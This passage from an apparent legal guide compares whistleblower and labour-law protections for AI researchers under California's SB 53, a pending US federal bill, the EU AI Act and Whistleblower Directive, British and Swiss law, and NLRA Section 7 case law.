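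If a whistleblower wins her case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. The new section doesn't list back pay or set a sum for damages, but it preserves her remedies under other California laws, and the Institute expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages. SB 53 left the civil penalty for retaliation at $10,000, while a large developer that misdescribes a catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

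### What the federal bill would protect

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. The bill has three Republican sponsors, including Grassley, and three Democratic sponsors. The House companion is H.R. 3460. The details below come from the Senate text.

The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Its definition of an employer covers almost any business that pays someone for work, so it would protect a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system at her hospital as well as a researcher at a frontier developer. The bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. It would protect employees and independent contractors during and after their work, including a tester whom an AI company pays directly. It is less clear whether it would protect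 a testing firm's employee if the AI company responded to her report by dropping the firm.

An "AI security vulnerability", one of two things a report could concern, is a security failure that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be roughly as capable as the best systems of the time, so weak security around an old model might not count.

Under the federal bill, an "AI violation" can be either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger can be lawful, and it doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. A reasonable belief is enough in both cases. Breaches of state law don't count under the first definition, so an employee who reported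 only that her company had missed an SB 53 deadline would still need California's protection.

She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to deal with the problem, which would usually include the company's lawyers and compliance staff. The bill does not protect reports to the press.

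An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedure and burdens of proof that apply to airline workers, which use the "contributing factor" standard. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, and her own bad faith had not caused the delay, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The six-year time limit that Legal 500 mentions applies to the court case, according to the bill's text. Under the aviation procedure, a worker has 90 days to file the initial complaint.

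The bill's remedies are better than those in most of the laws now protecting AI researchers. A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Grassley is concerned that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from coming forward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

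Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require an anonymous channel, updates to the reporter or notice to staff. It also offers no financial reward for reporting. But it contains nothing that would displace state law, so a Californian could use both laws.

### The attempt to pass it in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

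It is unclear who blocked the request for unanimous consent on Grassley's bill, or why. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Grassley's bill may not have been one of them. If a senator objected on the floor, the Congressional Record will show the senator's name and any reason given. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators oppose the bill.

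The federal bill has not passed, so employees cannot yet rely on its protections. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. That could help the bill, which has support from both parties, although Grassley will no longer chair his committee.

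### The three concerns under SB 53 and the federal bill

SB 53 gives the clearest help with the omitted evaluation. If the test was part of a large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk under its framework, the company had to publish a summary of the result, so leaving it out broke the law. Any California employee can report the violation. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it redacted and why if it can do so safely. If the test measured something else, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, SB 53 probably did not require the company to publish the result. The federal bill would protect the researcher if she reasonably believed that the omission was deceptive under federal law, or that the company was failing to deal with the danger the test revealed.

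In the lawful danger case, the researcher believes that users could get round a model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the Institute concludes that an attack directed by a human falls outside SB 53, no matter how large it is. The researcher could argue that a person who types one instruction and leaves the model to work overnight is not meaningfully overseeing it, but that argument conflicts with the Institute's reading. She would have a much stronger case if the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, because that part of the definition doesn't require the model to act alone.

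Under the federal bill, she would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, and that the company had not responded appropriately. She would not have to establish how much of the attack a human directed. The company would say that its safeguards were an appropriate response, but evidence that testers had defeated them within days would help her rebut that.

The unguarded weights almost exactly match what the federal bill covers, since letting hundreds of people copy a state-of-the-art model without leaving a trace is a security failure that could allow theft. The bill would not require a theft to have happened, or require the researcher to predict what a thief might do.

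Under SB 53, her position depends mainly on the company's framework, where a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by its own staff. If the company promises strict access controls in the framework but doesn't have them, it has broken the law and any employee can report it. If the framework is vague about access, she may have to report the weak security as a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes how a company stores a model, but she would still have to connect a possible theft to one of the listed kinds of catastrophe.

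### Other states and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also deal with frontier AI. Employees in those states depend less on a special AI law than Californians do, because their states' general whistleblower statutes already protect reports of substantial and specific dangers. Those statutes may also protect employees who report breaches of any new duties an AI law gives developers. Anyone hoping to rely on a separate employee protection in the RAISE Act or SB 315 would need to check that the current text contains one and that it is in force.

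Congress could weaken California's protections by passing a law that pre-empts, or overrides, state law on the same subject. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that section 9(b) would stop states from requiring developers to meet risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties. The description doesn't mention whistleblowers, but they could still lose protection. If California could no longer require a company to publish its risk assessments, an employee could not report a failure to publish them as a violation of state law. Section 1102.5 would still protect her if a federal law imposed a similar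 duty, because it also covers breaches of federal statutes. The protection for reports of catastrophic danger might also survive, because it doesn't depend on a breach of the transparency rules.

Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Obernolte wants to limit what states require of AI companies, but he also co-sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, which would protect those companies' employees.

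A broader proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years. Its effect would depend on what counts as an AI law. Section 1107.1 looks vulnerable because it applies only to AI developers. Section 1102.5 covers every industry, so it would be much harder to classify as an AI law. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze.

The White House has already opposed one state bill that would have let whistleblowers sue, Utah's HB 286. In February 2026 it told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate. The whistleblower clause was only a small part of the bill, so the bill's defeat doesn't show that the administration objects to protecting employees.

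### How broad the protection should be

SB 53 and the federal bill differ greatly in what an employee must reasonably believe before the law protects her report. SB 53 requires either a breach of the law or a narrowly defined catastrophe. The federal bill would also accept any substantial and specific danger that a company had failed to handle properly.

The main arguments for protecting only a narrow range of reports concern secrets and weak claims. Protecting more kinds of report creates more opportunities for confidential information to leave a company, which is why Bullock and Arnold warn about disgruntled employees. AI researchers also disagree widely about how dangerous their models are. A company could find it hard to dismiss a poor performer who had once written an alarming memo, because it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. The Institute sees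 some advantage in California's limit on who can report, since the people responsible for serious incidents are likely to be the best judges of them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* adds that some safety organisations, including a few that AI firms fund, fear that too much mandatory transparency could hold back competition. That objection applies mainly to publishing information, which a confidential report to a regulator does not do.

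Supporters of a broad trigger cite the Right to Warn signers' point that some dangers are not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Under California's law, an employee with such a concern would therefore need to identify a violation of law, whereas the federal bill would cover the concern if the danger was substantial and specific.

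The risk that a report will expose company secrets depends on who receives it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the press, and a researcher who warns her own manager reveals nothing outside the company. It is therefore hard to see why she should have to foresee more than 50 casualties before the law protects her warning. A legislature worried about leaks could protect internal reports of any serious danger and set a stricter test for reports to outsiders.

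Weak claims are a better reason for caution, because they can cost a company money even if no secret gets out. But even under a broad trigger, an employee needs reasonable grounds and a specific danger, and she must show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. New York has since 2022 protected reports of danger without requiring a violation. Researchers could check its court records to see whether that has led to many baseless claims against technology companies.

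## Protections in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, as under most of California's law, researchers are protected only if they report a breach of a rule. But the EU's rules for the most capable AI models are so general that a serious danger will often breach one of them. British law also protects researchers who report dangers that breach no rule, although it gives AI researchers no obvious regulator to report to.

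### How the AI Act brings in the Whistleblower Directive

The EU already had a general whistleblower law when it passed the AI Act in 2024. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. It covers breaches of EU rules in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, extends the Directive to infringements of the Act.

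Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had warned that, until then, the Directive would not automatically protect someone who reported a breach of the AI Act (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI insiders explains that an earlier report could still qualify if it also concerned one of the listed areas.

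The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change Article 87, but it postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a company that ignores one of those duties is not in breach, so its employees have less to report. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and enforcement of the Act began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

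A directive binds governments, not companies, so a researcher who sues a private employer has to rely on the national law that implements it. All member states had passed such a law by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch note that the Commission had found several of these laws deficient in the breaches they covered and in their protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. If a national law omits the Act, the researcher could argue that Article 87 of the Act fills the gap, because the Act is a regulation and applies directly, but a court would have to settle that point in her case.

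### Who can report in the EU, and to whom

The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it covers self-employed people, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and any company the reporter owns or works for. Cancelling a contract for services counts as retaliation. If an AI company drops an outside testing firm because one of the firm's testers reported a breach, the firm should therefore have a claim, which it would not have under SB 53.

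Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel for reports. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report, then three months to tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do. People can also go straight to the authority their country has designated, which has the same deadlines but can extend the three months to six in justified cases. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously keeps their protection if their identity comes out later.

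For frontier models, the most relevant authority is usually the European Commission's AI Office, which takes reports through the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Omnibus also made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, still expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. Reporting to one was hard in Ireland, which had not yet designated a regulator to receive reports about AI.

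The Directive can also protect a researcher who goes public, which neither SB 53 nor the US federal bill would do. She qualifies if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage would be irreversible.
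- Reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.
- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because it is colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence.

A company's plan to publish the weights of a dangerous model the next day might meet the first condition, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. But Koivula and Koch warn that countries have written this part of the Directive into law differently, often allowing public disclosure only as a last resort.

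### Evidence and proof under the Directive

A researcher who reports confidential evidence is safer under the European Union's Directive than in California. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she was reporting. She is also not liable for how she obtained the evidence, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Copying logs that she already uses at work is therefore much safer than breaking into a colleague's account. She should still leave out whatever the report doesn't need, such as details of the training method.

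The rules on proof also favour her. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had "duly justified grounds". US law requires the worker to show some causal link first, even under the "contributing factor" standard. Koivula and Koch read the Directive as requiring the employer to show that the dismissal was unrelated to the report. On that reading, the researcher in the earlier example who missed two deadlines would win, because the judge believes her report played a substantial part in her dismissal.

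Member states must provide full compensation and access to temporary relief during the case, but national law sets the details. An employment contract cannot waive these rights or commit the worker in advance to arbitration. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly report false information, but this does not apply to a researcher who makes an honest mistake.

### When a danger breaches no duty

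The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the EU rules it covers. A worker needs only a reasonable suspicion to report one, and can report a breach that has not yet happened if it is very likely to. But the Directive does not protect a researcher who reports a danger knowing that no rule applies to it, however serious the danger, though her country's law may.

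This requirement leaves out fewer dangers than California's equivalent, because the AI Act includes a broad duty to reduce risk. According to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them adversarially and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The definition of systemic risk on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread at scale. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, it sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

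A researcher who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak can therefore report a failure to mitigate a systemic risk. The company might reply that it followed an EU code of practice, which the Act lets developers use to show that they comply. Even if that reply rebuts her allegation, she could still be protected, because she needs only reasonable grounds for her belief.

The biggest gap concerns unreleased models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

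A researcher worried about an unreleased model has two arguments that the AI Act applies. First, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. Second, a company can put an AI system into service, as the Act defines it, by supplying the system for its own use in the EU, and that would end the exclusion for research and development. The second argument fails if the company uses the system only outside the EU.

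### What British law protects

Whistleblowers in Great Britain rely on Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. (Northern Ireland has similar rules of its own.) A worker must disclose information that, in her reasonable belief, tends to show that one of these has happened, is happening or is likely to happen:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
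- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

Parliament has since added sexual harassment to the list.

The item on health and safety applies even if no one has broken a law, and danger to one person is enough. It does not cover purely financial harm, so a researcher could use it to report a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, but not one that only helps them empty bank accounts.

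The word "likely" is a more serious obstacle. In *Kraus v Penna plc* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. But the Act refers to danger rather than injury, so a researcher can argue that releasing the model will probably put people in danger, and should not have to believe that an attack will probably happen.

The worker must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test in 2013, mainly to exclude private disputes about a worker's own contract. In *Chesterton Global Ltd v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a complaint about accounts affecting the pay of about 100 managers could meet the test. A warning about danger to the public should therefore meet it easily. The disclosure must also contain facts, so a bare accusation that the company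 is reckless would probably not qualify.

Under section 43B(2), the wrongdoing can happen outside the UK, and the "legal obligation" breached can come from foreign law. A researcher in London can therefore get British protection for telling her manager that the company has broken the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Section 1102.5 would not protect a colleague in San Francisco for reporting the same breach of the AI Act, because it covers only US rules.

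### Reporting outside the company in Britain

The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer. Every report in the table must first meet the tests above.

| Recipient | What else the worker must reasonably believe | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Nothing more | None |
| Lawyer | Nothing more | She is seeking legal advice |
| Prescribed person, an official or body that ministers have listed | The information is substantially true and the matter is within that person's remit | None |
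| Press or anyone else | The information is substantially true | She does not act for personal gain, going to that recipient is reasonable, and she meets one of the three conditions below |
| Press or anyone else, for an exceptionally serious matter | The information is substantially true | She does not act for personal gain, the matter really is exceptionally serious, and going to that recipient is reasonable |

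An ordinary disclosure to the press must meet one of three conditions: the worker has already told her employer or a prescribed person, she reasonably expects retaliation if she tells them, or no prescribed person covers the subject and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. An employee of a testing firm who finds a problem with an AI company's conduct can also tell that company, on the same terms as telling her own employer.

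Ministers set the list of prescribed persons in a 2014 order, which they have often amended. In June 2025 they added bodies that enforce sanctions, but the list still had no entry for AI safety. It did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, so a researcher who warned the Institute would have had to meet the same conditions for protection as one who went to a newspaper. Ministers can change the list at any time, so anyone planning to report outside the company would need to check the current version.

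Among the existing entries, the Information Commissioner covers personal data and the Competition and Markets Authority covers consumer protection. For danger to the public, the closest match may be a local council, because councils enforce health and safety law in most offices and can receive reports about risks that work activities pose to the public. But council inspectors normally check places like shops and restaurants, and are unlikely to know how to handle a cyber evaluation. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for matters that another prescribed person covers.

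### Proof and remedies in Britain

British law protects employees, agency workers and many individual contractors from their first day, but not people who genuinely run their own business. Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, but the other protected workers can claim for "detriment", which includes losing their contract.

If a company moves a researcher to less interesting work after a report, it must show why, and it loses if the report had more than a trivial influence. Dismissal claims are harder to win because the report must be the only or main reason. The researcher with two missed deadlines would win only if the tribunal decided that her report mattered more than the deadlines. Even then, the tribunal could reduce her compensation to reflect the 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway.

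Compensation in whistleblowing cases is uncapped, which matters to someone whose unvested shares are worth more than her salary. A tribunal can also order the company to take her back, although a company that refuses only has to pay more. Bad faith does not defeat a claim but can reduce the award by up to 25 per cent. An employee can apply for interim relief within seven days of her dismissal. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing.

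Section 43J of the Act also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

### The three concerns in Europe and Britain

**The omitted evaluation** fits British law well if the missing test revealed a danger to people. The Act lists deliberate concealment of evidence of such a danger, so the researcher doesn't have to show that the safety report was legally misleading. In the EU, she would need a breach. The company may have misled consumers or, if it also ignored the test internally, failed to assess a systemic risk properly. Leaving a result out of a public document does not necessarily break the AI Act if the company has documented the test and dealt with the risk.

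A researcher in Britain who reports a model that helps with cyberattacks needs to explain how the attacks would endanger someone's health or safety. A researcher in Paris needs to explain why the model's safeguards fall short of what Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires. If they do fall short, the developer is breaking EU law. The researcher in Paris also has an advantage if the likely damage is financial, because systemic risk under the Act can include harm to public security or society as a whole.

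The unguarded weights are the clearest case in the EU. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and Koivula and Koch give a report of inadequate protection as an example of what the Directive covers. The researcher doesn't have to predict what a thief would do. If the model is unreleased, however, the company could invoke the exclusion for development. In Britain, a report based on danger alone might fail because a theft may not be likely. But if the company sells the model in the EU, Article 55 applies wherever the company is based, and the London researcher can report the weak security as a breach of a legal obligation.

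### Which law governs a London or Zurich researcher

Employees who ordinarily work in London can rely on the Employment Rights Act even if their employer is American and their contract names California law. Section 204 makes the law governing the contract irrelevant. The Act would usually not cover a researcher who normally works in San Francisco and visits London for a month.

US whistleblower protections rarely cover work done abroad. In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the anti-retaliation provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank did not protect a man who worked in Canada for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. Anthropic's stock listing therefore gives its London staff much less protection than its California staff. British law can still protect a London researcher who reports suspected securities fraud to her manager, even if the law broken is American.

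Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area, so the Directive does not bind it. Koivula and Koch argue that someone outside the EU with an EU employment contract can use the Directive, which might help a Zurich researcher whose formal employer is an Irish subsidiary. The Directive's text does not settle the point, and most people who work in Zurich for a Swiss subsidiary have Swiss contracts. If a US parent company employs the researcher directly, Swiss law lets the two sides choose the law of the place where the employer is based, so her contract may specify which law applies.

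Swiss law gives a researcher in Zurich much less protection. Parliament rejected a bill on private-sector whistleblowing in 2020, which left general employment law to the courts, which expect a worker to tell her employer first, then the authorities, and the public only as a last resort. If the company dismisses her for a justified report, the dismissal still stands, and she can normally claim no more than six months' pay. To claim it, she must object in writing before her notice period ends. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code can also make it a crime to give a Swiss business secret to a foreign authority, so she should see a Swiss lawyer before she sends anything confidential to the AI Office in Brussels or the SEC in Washington.

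## When researchers act together: labour law and its limits

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act can protect a researcher who acts with or for her colleagues over something that affects them as workers. Unlike the whistleblower laws, it doesn't require her to report a violation or a danger. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act, which covers most AI companies. But staff who write open letters about AI usually want to protect the public, and it is unclear how far a law about working conditions helps them.

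### When one person's complaint counts as group action

Two researchers who send their manager a joint memo have clearly acted in concert, but it is harder to tell when a single researcher has. In *Meyers Industries* (1984), the Labor Board considered a driver who refused to drive an unsafe vehicle. Government safety rules supported him, but the Board held that his refusal was not concerted because he had acted only for himself. For the previous nine years, the Board had treated one worker's safety complaint as concerted unless colleagues disowned it.

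After an appeals court sent the case back, the Board kept its definition in 1986 but explained that it includes a worker who tries to start group action or who brings "truly group complaints" to management. An evaluator who tells her manager that she needs another week to test a model is probably speaking for herself. If three colleagues have told her they are short of time too, and she passes this on, she is raising a group complaint.

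In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court protected a lone driver who refused to drive an unsafe truck, but his union's contract gave drivers the right to refuse. By relying on that right, he was continuing what his colleagues had begun when they negotiated the contract. Most AI researchers have no union contract, so they normally have to meet the *Meyers* test.

The leading recent case is about COVID-19. Ronald Vincer made plastic parts at a factory in Pennsylvania. At a staff meeting in March 2020, he objected that the company lacked proper precautions and that employees should not be working. He later asked a manager about the rules for people returning after a possible exposure, and urged a colleague with health problems to raise his own concerns. The company fired him eight days after the meeting. In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), the Labor Board looked at all the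 circumstances and found that he had engaged in concerted activity. It also overruled *Alstate Maintenance*, a 2019 decision that had listed five signs that someone who speaks up at a meeting is trying to start group action:

- The employer called the meeting to announce a decision about working conditions.
- The decision affects several of the people there.
- The worker protests and does not merely ask how the decision will work.
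- Her complaint is about the effect on other staff, not only on herself.
- The meeting is the first chance anyone has had to respond.

A researcher would satisfy all five if she objected at an all-hands meeting to a newly announced release date that would keep her whole team working nights.

According to Berger's *Miller Plastic explores concertedness*, all the Board members thought that Vincer would have won even under the 2019 list. In *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. NLRB* (2025), the Third Circuit also agreed that he had acted in concert. The judges added that it didn't matter whether any colleague followed him, since otherwise a company could fire an organiser before anyone had time to join. They sent back only the question of whether the company would have fired him anyway. A future Board could therefore restore the 2019 list without changing the result in many cases.

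### What counts as mutual aid or protection

Section 7 protects workers who act together only if they are also seeking mutual aid or protection. Talking to colleagues about pay is a standard example, but workers can also seek changes their employer has no power to make. Staff at Eastex, a paper company in Texas, wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant. It urged them to oppose adding an anti-union "right-to-work" law to the state constitution, and criticised the president for vetoing a rise in the federal minimum wage. In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Section 7 covered both parts. Workers can use channels outside their own company, such as appeals to legislators, and can support the employees of other companies.

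Eastex already paid its workers more than the minimum wage. In the ruling, as reproduced by FindLaw, the court accepted that they still had an interest in the issue, partly because other workers they helped might support them in a later dispute. An AI researcher could rely on the same reasoning when campaigning for better treatment of staff at a rival company.

The Court also said that at some point the link between a cause and employees' interests becomes too weak. The D.C. Circuit (1981) read *Eastex* to mean that the protection is "not infinite", but neither court drew a precise line. Engineers at a construction company were clearly protected when they wrote to members of Congress opposing looser rules on recruiting foreign engineers, because the change threatened their own jobs. The Labor Board found that the company broke the law by threatening reprisals, and the Ninth Circuit upheld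 its findings in *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976).

The Board has sometimes read "mutual aid or protection" much more narrowly. In its 2019 *Alstate* decision, it held that an airport worker's complaint about a customer's poor tips did not qualify, because tips were a matter between worker and customer. Berger points out that *Miller Plastic* left this part of the decision in place. If the Board considers tips too remote from working conditions, researchers can expect difficulty arguing that concerns about the future of humanity qualify.

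### When disloyalty forfeits protection

Workers can also lose protection by attacking their employer's product. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*, the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had distributed handbills during a contract dispute. The handbills criticised the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute, and the Court treated this as disloyalty. The Labor Board now generally protects workers' appeals to the public if the workers make clear that the appeal relates to a labour dispute and it is not too disloyal, reckless or maliciously false.

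Courts disagree about how far labour law protects workers who criticise their employer's product. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota who wanted paid sick leave put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one. They told customers that staff could not call in sick. The Labor Board protected the workers because the posters were about sick leave. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), the full Eighth Circuit disagreed and found the posters disloyal because the workers had told the public that the food might be unsafe. The D.C. Circuit had been more tolerant a year earlier, in a case about satellite television technicians who criticised their employer on the news.

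A public statement that "this model is unsafe because managers gave us four days to test it" closely resembles the sandwich posters. Both combine a complaint about a working condition with a warning to customers that the product is dangerous. The Eighth Circuit's view of disloyalty may still affect a researcher in California, which is outside that circuit, because a company that loses before the Labor Board can appeal in any circuit where it does business. A large AI company could probably choose the court with the strictest view of disloyalty.

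### Is danger to the public a working condition?

Neither the Labor Board nor any court appears to have answered this question for AI staff. The nearest guidance comes from cases about workers whose own working conditions are closely connected to other people's safety.

A nurse in New York helped write a critical report for the body that inspected her hospital, and the hospital dismissed her. In *Misericordia Hospital Medical Center v. NLRB* (1980), the Second Circuit upheld the Labor Board's ruling for her, reasoning that patients' welfare and nurses' working conditions are often inseparable. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The heat must have affected the staff too, but a majority of the Board found that the nurses had called on the residents' behalf and held that Section 7 did not protect the call.

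The Board made a similar distinction in *Five Star Transportation* (2007). School bus drivers had written to a school committee that was about to give its bus contract to a new company, which then declined to hire them. The Board protected drivers who had written about their pay and conditions, but not those who had only raised general safety concerns or attacked the company. The drivers had all written to the same committee about the same contract, so their protection depended largely on what each had written. The First Circuit upheld the decision.

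An AI company would rely on those rulings. It could add that an AI catastrophe would harm researchers as members of the public, not as employees. If that kind of interest were enough, Section 7 would cover every political cause, since pollution and government policy affect workers too. The company could also argue that deciding which products to release is part of running a business. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not negotiate with a union over some decisions of that kind, although workers can still have a right to protest those decisions.

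Researchers would answer that, for many of them, model safety is their job. A release schedule determines how many nights an evaluator works, whether she has to approve results she hasn't checked, and who takes the blame when something goes wrong. *Sustainability Meets Solidarity* (Gaskins, 2026) similarly argues that Section 7 can protect climate campaigns at work if employees present climate change as a workplace issue. This question arose in 2020, when Amazon fired two designers who had led a staff climate campaign and also spoken up for warehouse workers. A regional office of the Labor Board found merit in their complaint, but Amazon settled in 2021, so there was no ruling on whether the climate campaign alone would have been protected.

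Under the existing cases, researchers who write a letter warning of danger to the public have the better argument if the letter itself connects that danger to their own work; otherwise, the company does. For example, "We want two more weeks of testing, because staff are approving results they have had no time to check" is a complaint about working conditions that also serves the public.

By this standard, the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter was in a fairly strong position. Its signers were worried about danger to the public, but they mostly asked for changes to their own terms and conditions of employment, such as protection from retaliation.

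### Supervisors, managers and contractors

The Act protects "employees", and its definition leaves out several groups who often sign letters about AI.

A statutory supervisor has at least one of twelve kinds of authority over other workers, such as hiring, promoting, disciplining or assigning them, and uses independent judgement in exercising it. Authority to recommend such actions is enough if managers normally follow the recommendations. Under the Board's *Oakwood Healthcare* decision (2006), choosing a person's main duties counts as assigning, but giving out individual tasks does not. Directing other people's work counts only if the employer holds the supervisor accountable for how well they do it. Someone can be a supervisor while spending as little as 10 to 15 per cent of her time on these functions.

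Whether a researcher counts as an employee or a supervisor depends on her authority over colleagues, not her job title. A research lead who plans experiments for five colleagues, reviews their code and sits on hiring panels is probably an employee if someone else decides on pay and promotion. She is probably a supervisor if her ratings effectively determine her colleagues' bonuses. The company has to prove that she is a supervisor, but a researcher who relies on that could spend years arguing about her status.

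The Supreme Court also excludes managerial employees, who help make the employer's policies or have real discretion in carrying them out, even if nobody reports to them. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it applied this exclusion to professors who effectively decided what their university taught and whom it admitted. But the Court accepted that engineers who lead project teams are usually employees, despite being responsible for planning and for evaluating the team. Most researchers are in a similar position. The company would have a better argument for excluding someone who wrote its safety framework or can veto a release.

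Under the Act, the more influence an employee has over the company's decisions about risk, the more likely she is to lose protection. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite, protecting employees who report danger only if they are responsible for risk. A senior safety lead is therefore usually better off reporting under a whistleblower law than signing a joint letter.

A company can normally dismiss a supervisor for signing a letter with her team, even though the Act may protect the team members who sign it. But under the Board's *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* decision (1982), it cannot dismiss her for refusing an order to break the Act, such as an order to punish two of her research staff for a protected letter.

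The Act does not protect independent contractors. Whether someone is a contractor depends on factors such as who controls the work and who bears the financial risk. A tester employed by an outside firm has Section 7 rights as an employee of that firm. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the Labor Board's decision in *American Federation for Children* (2023) restored protection for employees who support contractors, interns and other non-employees. Staff at an AI company could therefore campaign for better terms for the freelance testers who attack its models, although the testers themselves would be taking a risk by joining in.

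### What the Labor Board can do, and what it may change

A worker cannot sue her employer under Section 7. Instead, she files a charge with the Labor Board, and its general counsel decides whether to prosecute. No court can review a decision not to prosecute, according to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

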